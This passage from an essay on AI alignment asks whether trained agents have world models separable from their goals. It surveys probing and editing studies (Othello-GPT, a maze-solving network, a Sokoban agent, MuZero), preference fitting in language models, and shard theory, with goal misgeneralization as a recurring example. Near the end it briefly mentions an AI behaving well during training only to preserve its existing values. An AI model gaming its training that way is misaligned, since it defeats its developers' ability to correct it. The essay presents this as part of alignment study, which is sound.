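Simple bets reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half. An analyst can learn more by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. Ten such choices, with lotteries at evenly spaced odds, determine the probability to within 0.05 if the agent always chooses correctly.

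The robot needs a set of predictions about future observations for this. These predictions can serve the same purpose as a hidden state without including a variable for one, and Nayebi notes that different hidden dynamics can lead to identical behaviour in such tests. This mathematically supports the earlier worry that a robot could forecast tomorrow's reading from all the past readings without having a variable for infection. Such an agent has something that values over observations can refer to, but the patient wants to be strong, not just to have readings that suggest it.

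In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has to work in several environments and isn't told which one it is in. Imagine two wards where patients with the same symptoms need different drugs, because the bacteria in one ward are resistant. They prove that if the agent does nearly as well as possible in both wards, its memory must differ between them when it chooses a drug. For example, suppose the agent always reaches this decision, and its total loss in each ward is at most a tenth of the loss from giving the wrong drug. Ignoring any discount for delay, the distributions of its memory states in the two wards must then differ by at least 0.8, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

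This theorem doesn't require the agent to distinguish between two strains that call for the same drug, even if one of them would leave the patient weaker for years. If none of the robot's goals depended on that lasting weakness, it could perform almost perfectly without representing the difference she cares about most. Another theorem in the paper shows that an agent's memory is enough to reconstruct the local effects of its actions, but only if that memory contains what is needed to evaluate a rich set of additional test goals.

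### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can look for a world model inside a trained network instead of deducing that it must contain one. The standard example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues built in 2022. They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from transcripts that listed only the squares played, and gave it neither the board nor the rules. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity, and found that the probes could predict what was on each square. When they edited the activity so that a probe would predict a different disc, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

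This is better evidence for the first part of the separability assumption than any of the theorems, because it concerns variables inside the network that nobody had built in. Researchers have also used related methods to find signs of planning inside a model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

But Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes worked much better when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white, which researchers had looked for first. If an engineer wanted the network to favour black and attached that goal to the variable the network actually had, the goal would switch sides after every move.

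Because the researcher chooses a probe's categories and trains its classifier, it can be unclear how much of the model is in the network and how much is in the probe. Editing the network's activity helps, because it shows whether the output depends on what the probe reads. Richens and colleagues warn that this test risks being circular, because expecting sensible behaviour after an edit is close to assuming that the network has a causal model. The objection seems too strong for Othello-GPT, which could have failed the test by producing moves that fit neither the original board nor the edited one.

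### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network may contain information about the state of its world and still not rely on it when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training networks a little further on small new tasks and examining how they generalised. If a network has learned that two situations are really the same, it should treat them alike in the new task.

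Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from geometric patterns, and Newton later explained those patterns with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. The researchers trained a network of 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. In the correct formula, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. Three depended on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities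 gave the correct formula every time.

The test is somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a network that receives only positions has little chance to learn the mass, which the comparison model was given. That may explain part of the failure, but not the errors about distance, which one can calculate from the positions.

The researchers ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the networks on a few examples. They then measured whether different sequences of moves that led to the same board got the same label, and whether different boards tended to get different labels. A perfect score on either measure is 1. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second after learning to predict Othello moves. The same transformer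 without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Four other types of network improved on the first measure after training, though none came close to a perfect score.

The networks tended to make the mistake of treating two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. This makes sense because the original training task rewarded predicting the next move, which did little to encourage distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. It also agrees with Nayebi, who emphasises that competence at a set of tasks requires only the distinctions those tasks test.

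These results are compatible with the findings about Othello-GPT. A probe shows what one can read from a network's activity, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured what the network uses when it learns a new task. A network could represent a fairly complete board and still generalise according to which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues' finding is the more worrying one for the two alignment problems. If engineers taught a network a goal from a few examples, it might attach the goal to whichever grouping is easiest to learn from, even if a better variable was available.

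### One model or many?

De Blanc's robot has a single model, which its engineers replace entirely. In the procedure of Richens and colleagues, the analyst combines an agent's answers to separate questions into one table of probabilities for the entire environment. The proof allows the agent to produce those answers with different mechanisms, so the table does not show that the agent has a single model like the robot's.

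*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Richens also worked on, suggests that agents may need less than a full model. For example, instructing a robot arm to pick up a block makes sense when its hand is next to the block, but from across the room the hand would close on nothing. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve a set of such intended outcomes must have a partial world model, which makes predictions only for a relevant subset of situations and actions. In their tabletop tasks, planning with partial models obtained from language models earned higher rewards than planning with full ones.

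The evidence from inside networks also leans towards many local models, at least for small networks. The laws of force that the orbit network seemed to follow changed from one sample to the next. Vafa and colleagues cite a separate study of a network trained on Othello, which found that its internal calculations resembled a "bag of heuristics" more than one coherent model. Larger networks with more varied training may be more unified, since one general rule takes up less room than many special ones, but none of these experiments tests that.

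A capable agent probably contains something that values could be defined over. It can't succeed at long and varied goals without information about what its actions lead to, and Othello-GPT shows that training alone can produce readable variables that affect what a network does. The first part of the separability assumption is therefore often partly true. It is still doubtful that the agent will have one variable for each thing people care about and use it wherever it is relevant.

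If a trained agent has no single world model, an ontological crisis could affect only part of it. Suppose the robot has one local model for choosing drugs and another for planning exercise, and each estimates the patient's strength differently. The two estimates could disagree even before anyone replaced either model, and a utility function over "strength" would have to use one or combine them. If further training then reorganised the drug model, the robot might keep planning her exercise for the sake of her strength but choose her drugs for some other purpose.

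## Can a trained system's goals be separated from its world model?

The second part of the separability assumption is that an agent's values are a function of the variables in its world model. To check this for a trained robot, an engineer has to find its values as well as its model. The obvious method is to infer the robot's goal from its actions. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour.

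Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that inferring an agent's preferences from its behavior requires assumptions that no amount of observation can supply. They were writing about AI systems that learn what people want by observing them, but the argument applies to any agent that might be irrational.

### Three goals for one policy

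The paper divides an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each state. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ fits an agent with policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

Many pairs fit the hospital robot's two-line policy, which is to treat on a high reading and wait on a normal one. The proof uses three that one can construct for any policy whatsoever:

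| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for treating on a high reading or waiting on a normal one, 0 for anything else | Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for treating on a high reading or waiting on a normal one, 0 for anything else | Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and always follows the two-line policy |

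Suppose an assistant took over from the robot and tried to achieve the robot's goals. If it assumed the robot was rational, it would do what the robot did. If it assumed the robot was anti-rational, it would treat patients with normal readings and leave the others alone. If it assumed the robot's reward was always 0, it could do anything.

The sensible interpretation is that the robot wants patients to be free of infection and plans well. One can also reverse this and say that the robot wants patients infected but always picks the action it expects to serve that goal worst. Tests in new environments don't distinguish the two interpretations. If the bacteria become resistant, for example, the robot stops treating under either interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, so further observation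 would add nothing.

One measure of the possible damage is regret, which is how much less reward a policy gets than the best policy would. Whatever policy the assistant chooses, some reward function consistent with everything the assistant has seen gives that policy at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The paper measures how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Reversing a pair only adds two minus signs, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple. The three pairs in the table are also nearly as simple as any fitting pair can be. Given a program for any fitting pair, a few more lines of code can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy, then build each of the three pairs from that policy.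 If the shortest program for a fitting pair is 10,000 bits long and the extra lines take 50, each of the three needs at most 10,050.

The result depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character "0". The paper therefore restricts its claim to languages that can express these basic operations briefly, which is a mild restriction.

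Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair for people is much more complex than the three in the table. In experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, so any account contains information about whoever wrote it. The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for machines. If engineers wrote a robot's program as an expected-utility calculation, the sensible pair might be the shortest. Even then, it would be only slightly simpler than the pairs in the table.

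People do often agree about what others want, and the paper concludes that they must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Engineers have extra information of this kind about a trained robot, because they know which reward they used and that training strengthened the actions that earned it. This makes the anti-rational interpretation implausible. But training would strengthen a habit of treating high readings as much as it would a desire for cures.

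We could try to exclude the habit by requiring rewards to depend only on states of the world. This would rule out the first two rows of the table, which reward actions, but not the constant reward in the last row or the reversed robot that wants infections. Behaviour alone therefore supports only an as-if description, and to learn more we have to know how the system is built.

### MuZero's made-up states

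MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, looks at first like a good example of a system whose goals are separate from its world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Its predecessor AlphaZero needed a game's rules to plan. MuZero planned with a model it had learned instead, and it still matched AlphaZero at the three board games.

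MuZero uses three functions, all of them neural networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $s^0$. To consider an action $a^k$, MuZero puts it and the current hidden state into $g$, which outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ then gives the probability of each next move and the value of the state, which is the total reward MuZero predicts from there on. MuZero chooses a move by searching through many imagined sequences of actions and combining these predictions. In board games, it ran 800 simulations per search.

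During training, the program predicts five steps ahead along a sequence of moves that it played. It compares its predictions with the rewards it received, the moves its search recommended and the values it later calculated, and adjusts all three networks together. It doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state's only purpose is to predict policies, values and rewards, and that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

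This saves a lot of capacity, since a program that has to predict every pixel of a video game spends much of its capacity on scenery. But it also means that MuZero's goal has shaped its model from the start. In the equations above, the same network predicts both the next state and the reward.

A hospital robot built like this and rewarded only for clearing infections might therefore have no variable for patients' strength. If its engineers later wanted it to protect their strength, they could change the reward, but the old model might lack the information needed to predict the new reward. They would then have to retrain the model too.

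Replacing only the model wouldn't be safe either. A newly trained $h$ might use the same numbers for quite different situations, and the old $f$ would then calculate values from an encoding it wasn't trained on. MuZero's values are a function of its model's variables, as the second part of the assumption requires. But those variables mean nothing apart from the task, so this function is not a utility function over independently described states of the world. Amir and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for biological minds, in which goals determine the states an agent distinguishes.

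The accuracy of MuZero's model also depends on the agent's policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for short sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The predictions were good for one or two steps but got worse as the sequences got longer, even for actions the agent normally took. They were worst for actions it was unlikely to take. In the two control tasks, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

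He and colleagues then let the agents plan without their usual preference for familiar moves. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the learned values at the end of each search with the results of random play inside the model. Planning partly worked for the pole but failed completely for the spacecraft and in Breakout. The learned policy normally keeps the search close to actions that the model predicts well, and without it the search went where the model was wrong.

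In the original Go experiments, MuZero planned as well as AlphaZero did with the true rules, even when it searched for about a hundred times longer than in training. This does not necessarily contradict the 2023 results, because the learned policy guided those searches. The 2023 experiments also used much simpler tasks, and He and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to systems with additional training objectives, such as reconstructing what the agent sees. The model in such a system would contain more information that is irrelevant to the current goal, which is wasteful if the system only has to play Breakout but useful if someone may want to change its goal.

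### A value function that reads a world model

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expects advanced AI to have more clearly separate parts, because he thinks the human brain does. The design in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) has a world model, a planner and a value function, all of which learn continuously, and a reward function that the programmers write. The planner proposes plans, the world model predicts their outcomes, and the value function evaluates whether those outcomes would be good. This is an actor-critic design, with the planner as the actor and the value function as the critic.

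The value function takes the world model's latent variables as its input. In Byrnes's example, a person can like football only if her world model contains the concept of football. She might enjoy a pattern of sights and sounds she has never imagined, but she can't like it in advance or plan to bring it about. She can also like the idea that the universe is infinite, even though no simple reward function could detect whether it is.

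The programmers' reward function has different inputs, which might include whether someone is pressing a button or whether a thermometer shows a normal reading. The learning algorithm estimates which concept in the world model was responsible for each reward and raises the value of that concept, but the estimate may be wrong. Byrnes illustrates this kind of error with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, but was coming down with flu.

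Of these designs, this one comes closest to what the theory assumes. Its values are in a known place, and they are a function of latent variables that also help predict the world. For such an agent, the pointers problem would be the practical problem of getting the value function to respond to the right concept.

However, a value function of this kind is not a utility function. Byrnes imagines an agent that wants to invent a better microscope and realises that a smaller laser would make this possible. Its value function then has to give the smaller laser a high value too. In Byrnes's view, the brain's value function doesn't seem to have a built-in distinction between things wanted for themselves and things wanted for what they lead to. The high value of the smaller laser therefore depends partly on a belief about how microscopes work.

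The same would be true of a hospital robot that gave a high value to a dose of antibiotic. If the bacteria became resistant, that value ought to fall, even though the robot's ultimate goal has not changed. Engineers who copied the value function into a robot with a better world model would copy old beliefs about antibiotics along with the goal.

The goal would also change as the model changed. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes stresses that an agent that keeps learning in this way can come to think of its environment differently, and may lose the good intentions it had earlier. *My AGI Threat Model* describes an agent whose goal is "Do what I want you to do", where "I" is the programmer. At first the agent assumes the programmer has one consistent set of wishes. It later learns that people have contradictory wishes that depend on the situation, and the meaning of its goal becomes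 unclear. This is almost the original form of an ontological crisis, but with a learned value function instead of a written utility function.

All of this is a forecast about a system nobody has built. Byrnes thinks it has more in common with MuZero than with a language model, but MuZero is also an example of how engineers may merge the world model and the critic. Training one network to predict states, rewards and values together is easier than training a separate critic on top of a finished world model, and it works well.

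### The cheese in the maze

Model-free agents have no components labelled "model" and "value", so researchers have to find out what their networks do. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that another team had trained to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. Its input is an image of the maze, and it can move in four directions or stay still. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right.

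When the cheese isn't in the top-right corner, the network sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that in new situations a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two destinations. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances in the maze predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time.

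One of these distances is hard to explain by a utility function over destinations. The network's choice depended on the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Suppose the cheese is just behind a wall, thirty steps away by the only path. An agent that valued cheese and disliked walking would consider the thirty steps and ignore the straight-line distance, but this network is more likely to go if the cheese is close in a straight line. One could write an as-if utility function in which nearby cheese is worth more, but "wants cheese when cheese is close" describes the behaviour more directly. Shard theorists expect values to depend on context in this way.

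The researchers then looked for the cheese inside the network. About halfway through, the network's activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. They found eleven channels by eye that had high numbers at the position corresponding to the cheese. To test these channels, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activity with their activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

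When the researchers set a single point in one channel to a high value, changing one number out of 32,768, the network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the cheese's location must also affect the network in ways they did not find. No method could send the network everywhere, and places far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. The network sometimes did not go to the edited location, just as it sometimes did not go to real cheese.

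Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but the channels could equally be called part of a world model, because they record where the cheese is. The edit may have changed the network's goal, or it may have kept cheese as the goal and made the network act as if there were cheese at the new place. Another of their experiments favours the second interpretation. They calculated the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference. The network then often behaved as if there were no cheese at that spot.

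That ambiguity matters for the separability assumption because an engineer who wants to transfer the network's goal to a new model has to know which part of the network is the goal. The channel that is the obvious candidate may be only the map. The rest of the goal would then be whatever later layers do with the map, and the researchers did not isolate that.

The edits also worked in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese difference made the network much less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar quantity for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. If the network used a single utility function to compare a score for the cheese with a score for the corner, each edit should work in both directions, unless the scores were already near some limit. The experiment therefore supports a context-dependent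 preference with a readable input, and gives little support to a utility function over states of the maze.

### Plans without a separate forecast

The Sokoban agent has a more complicated task. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained the agent for 250 million steps without giving it a predictive model. Its network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move.

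They guessed that if the agent plans, it might track, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". They trained small probes to predict these values from the 32 numbers that each layer stores for the square. The probes did much better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed a good deal about its own future moves.

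When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles, the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves, its plans improved during the wait.

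To find out whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then edited its activity so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the right direction at the beginning of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random settings. Each figure is an average over five sets of probes, tried on 200 puzzles of each type:

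| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random probes | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates with random probes varied widely between sets, but the difference is large in most columns. This is good evidence that the agent really plans, rather than just being describable as if it did.

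The finding by Bush and colleagues is weaker evidence for a world model separate from the agent's goals. An ordinary forecast describes what would happen after any action, including ones the agent will never take. The variables they found describe what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result. "This box will move left" is both a prediction and an intention, and when the researchers edited it, they changed both. The network may also contain forecasts for actions it has rejected, since it seems to detect when a route is blocked, but the evidence that it evaluates plans this way is mostly suggestive examples.

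The trained agent's goal does seem to be separate from any particular plan, which is part of what the theory requires. After a successful edit, the agent still put every box on a target, but by a worse route. However, nobody has located the goal in the network or replaced it with another, such as keeping the boxes off the targets. The agent had the same goal throughout its training, so nothing in training required the network to store it in a form that anyone could change. A utility of 1 for a solved puzzle is still only an as-if description of what the network does, even if the planning is real.

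### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can study a language model's preferences by asking it, because it will compare any two outcomes they can describe, as often as they like. This removes one difficulty with the robot on the ward, whose ordinary work revealed almost none of the choices that Savage's theorem requires.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this to test whether models' choices fit a consistent utility function. In this kind of experiment, a model has to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or in another. The researchers then look for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Since models don't always give the same answer to the same question, the usual method treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average. If outcome $i$ has average utility $\mu_i$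 and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the probability of choosing it over $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. For example, if the averages are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses the better outcome about 76% of the time. A model whose choices went round in circles would fit badly whatever numbers one tried.

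Mazeika and colleagues report that a utility function fits the choices of more capable models better. They conclude that models develop value systems their developers did not program, and propose examining and controlling those value systems directly instead of adjusting only the models' behaviour.

Later work confirms that the choices are consistent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and four sets of outcomes. Three sets covered lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth covered political policies. They fitted the utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and 88.9% of the time in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and outcome set.

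That rules out random answers, but it doesn't show that the model has a utility function inside it, because coherent answers can have other causes. A more capable model would also be more consistent about which of two rivers is longer, and that wouldn't show that it prefers long rivers. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a language model's competent output comes almost entirely from imitating what people would write in similar circumstances, though he expects this to become less true as developers use more reinforcement learning. If so, a consistent ranking of outcomes may reflect consistent human writing about them, or the persona (the character that developers have trained the model to play).

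*Utility Engineering* also uses probes to search the models' internal activity for the utilities. A successful probe would show that the network calculates something like the ranking when given a description of an outcome. To show that the ranking guides the network's actions, researchers would have to edit the ranking and see what changed, as with the maze and Sokoban agents, or observe the model in situations where the ranking should matter.

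### The same outcome in different words

A utility function over states of the world gives each state one number, regardless of how the state is described. If 300 people are ill, a treatment that saves 100 of them must get the same score as one under which 200 die. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests models with rewordings of this kind and compares the principles they state with the choices they make in concrete situations. Small changes to a prompt could change which option a model chose. Zhou and Ackerman cite related findings that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it.

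The format of the question matters as well as the wording. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines systems in which a language model reads a description of what a person likes and, on her behalf, gives numerical ratings to items and to offers of an item at a given price. If all the ratings came from one utility in dollars, the value of an offer would be the value of the item minus its price. A lamp worth $40 to her and offered for $20 would then be exactly as attractive as a chair worth $60 and offered for $40. The study concludes that the ratings do not fit one such utility. It compares the models' average ratings across the two kinds of question, so random variation in single answers does not explain the mismatch.

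This finding is limited because the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, not reporting their own. The test also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same. A person short of money would fail it too, because she would mind the difference between $20 and $40 more than the formula allows. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who hopes that a language model can supply the patient's utility function from a description of her.

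The results on consistency and inconsistency are compatible. A model can rank hundreds of outcomes in a stable order when every question has the same form, and rank them differently when the form changes. In that case, the fitted utilities are a good as-if description of how the model answers one kind of question, but a utility over states of the world would have to work across question formats.

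### Do preferred outcomes motivate a model?

A stronger test is whether the fitted utilities predict what a model does when it isn't asked about its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman gave their seven models four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was selected as the best. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models then compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which was which.

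The models did not write better for the outcomes they ranked highly, although they should have if they had wanted those outcomes. Excluding ties, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models could produce better work on request, and the judges could evidently detect it. When the researchers added a passage about how important it was to do well, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling the model a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one led to a win rate of 61.2%.

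The models' work for the preferred outcomes was no better than their work when the prompt offered no outcome. This counts against the explanation that the two outcomes were too similar to make a difference, although both options saved lives in three of the four sets, and a model might reasonably do its best for either. The experiment can't exclude the possibility that the models doubted the sponsor existed, but they did respond when success would lead the same imaginary sponsor to fund something harmful, of a kind that developers had probably trained them to avoid. Their work then won only 40.5% of the time against work written with no sponsor, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals.

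Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that its preferences motivate its behaviour elsewhere. This is right for the quality of the model's writing, but may not be for other behaviour. They mention a study in which models' preferences predicted which donations they advised and which requests they refused, while effects on performance were mixed or absent. Advice about donations is close to the original question of which outcome is better, so it is unsurprising that the same ranking appears there.

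The models' response to harmful outcomes looks more like a trained reaction to a kind of request than the bottom of a general preference scale. If they had such a scale, their work should also improve, at least a little, when a favourite outcome replaces a disliked one. For now, the fitted utilities are best understood as a summary of the models' answers, and the few preferences shown to affect their work depend on the context.

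## Can an agent without a utility function have an ontological crisis?

According to shard theory, context-dependent preferences like the maze network's are normal in a trained mind. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out the theory in a series of essays on how people form values and what that suggests about AI. If they are right, a trained agent has no single goal that a new world model could leave undefined, and ontological crises may be a problem only for theoretical agents.

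### Many influences on each decision

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes how one might form. Someone sees a friend smile, and the reward centre in her brain responds. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough repetitions, similar thoughts come to her more readily in similar situations. She hasn't worked out how much friendship is worth compared with everything else, and she may hardly think of the friend when she is alone at work.

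A utility function scores states of the world, whereas a shard makes certain actions and thoughts more or less likely. One shard theorist, in a comment on Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, argues that a perfectly anti-rational shard therefore cannot exist. On this view, an influence that makes someone buy ice cream is an ice-cream shard, and it is incoherent to say that it opposes ice cream but pursues that aim badly. This would rule out the reversed robot that supposedly wanted patients infected. Much ambiguity remains, however, because an influence that responded to sugar or to hot days could lead to the same purchases.

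Shards still need a world model, because a friendship shard must respond to a representation of the friend. Shard theory therefore keeps the identifiable variables of the separability assumption but drops the single function that scores them. One critic asks why shard theorists separate the model from the shards, when the brain's learning from rewards and its modelling of the world seem entangled. The question is fair, because MuZero's goal shaped its model from the start, which shows that a system can be built with the two entangled.

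Some defenders of the theory also doubt that minds ever completely replace their models. A child loves her mother for years before she learns that people are made of cells. Biology gives her a second description of her mother, but her affection still responds to the first. Soares and Arbital suggest models with several levels for much the same reason, but on this account the levels develop through ordinary learning.

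### Losing the ghosts

Demski's ghost example, in which people have explained their whole morality in terms of the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts, looks like a hard case for this view. A shard theorist, replying to Demski, asks how many of a person's shards take the ghost variable as an input. (The commenter originally supposed that many did, but later changed this to "a few".) When the person learns that there are no ghosts, the variable becomes false in every shard that uses it, and the other shards work as before. She still protects her family, because the shards that make her do so respond to her family. The commenter accepts that one could contrive a mind whose values mostly depended on a variable that learning would remove, but doesn't find this particularly worrying.

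Suppose four shards push a man towards telling the truth, with strengths of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and he lies only if the temptation is greater than their total. The weakest shard depends on his belief in ghosts. If he stops believing in them, the total falls from 8 to 7, so he behaves differently only when the temptation is between 7 and 8. If he instead had a utility function whose only input was the happiness of ghosts, he would lose every reason to tell the truth.

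However, someone who learns that there are no ghosts still has the concept of a ghost. He can ask whether there is one in the room, and the answer is always no. In the crisis that de Blanc described, the new ontology may lack the concept. A shard can also lose its variable in this way if further training reorganises the network. The shard will still receive a number, because connections in a neural network always carry one, but that number may now represent something else.

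The reply also explains what the man will do, but not whether he should be content with it. In Demski's final version of the example, the believers didn't trust their own reactions to the news. A man whose honesty survives can still wonder whether it is a leftover from a false religion. The commenter concedes that the reply may not address the problems Demski had in mind, and I think it doesn't address this one.

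### A longer corridor

De Blanc's corridor shows how an agent can fail even though it has no goal to translate. Suppose engineers train two robots in the four-cell corridor. Both start at the left end and earn a reward for finishing at the right end. One learns the policy "move right until the end is visible", and the other learns "move right three times". Both succeed every time. Starting them from other cells wouldn't reveal the difference, because a robot that tries to go past the end stays where it is.

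Then the engineers move both robots to a corridor of five cells. The first makes four moves and reaches the end, while the second makes three and stops one cell short. Neither robot has a utility function that could become undefined. De Blanc's agent had to search for a map between two models before it could plan, and an engineer could have noticed that it was stuck. But the second robot does what it did in training and fails without any signal.

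The failure can be hard to spot even in the results. If the second robot starts from a random cell of the new corridor, it fails only when it starts at the left end, so it succeeds 80% of the time. In a corridor of $n \geq 4$ cells, its success rate is $4/n$, which falls to half only when the corridor is twice its original length.

Training could easily produce both tendencies in one robot, because every success reinforces both. After three moves in the longer corridor, one tendency would push the robot to take another step and the other would push it to stop, and the robot would follow the stronger one. An engineer could in principle detect that conflict inside the network. She could also prevent the problem by training the robot in corridors of several lengths, but only if she anticipated that the length might change.

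This is goal misgeneralization, not an ontological crisis by the strict definition, but it has a similar origin. De Blanc's agent had a goal written for a corridor of four cells, and the second robot has a policy that works only in a corridor of at most four. The second robot's assumption about the world is in its policy rather than its goal, and nothing checks whether that assumption holds.

### Training an agent to seek diamonds

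In the diamond problem, as Arbital posed it, programmers have to write down what a diamond is. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) instead proposes letting the AI learn its concepts first, then using rewards to train it to base its decisions on one of them.

In the first stage, the AI learns to predict a large, varied dataset with more material about diamonds than usual. It also learns to imitate people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the AI to form a concept of diamond much like ours if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

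Engineers then give the AI a robot body and reward it for approaching a diamond. The network already represents the diamond in front of it, so a fairly direct change to the network produces the tendency "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". But a tendency to approach shiny things would earn the same reward. The engineers therefore replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or another shiny white object, and penalise the robot for approaching. Turner wants them to do this before the robot knows it is in training and could behave well just to keep its existing values.

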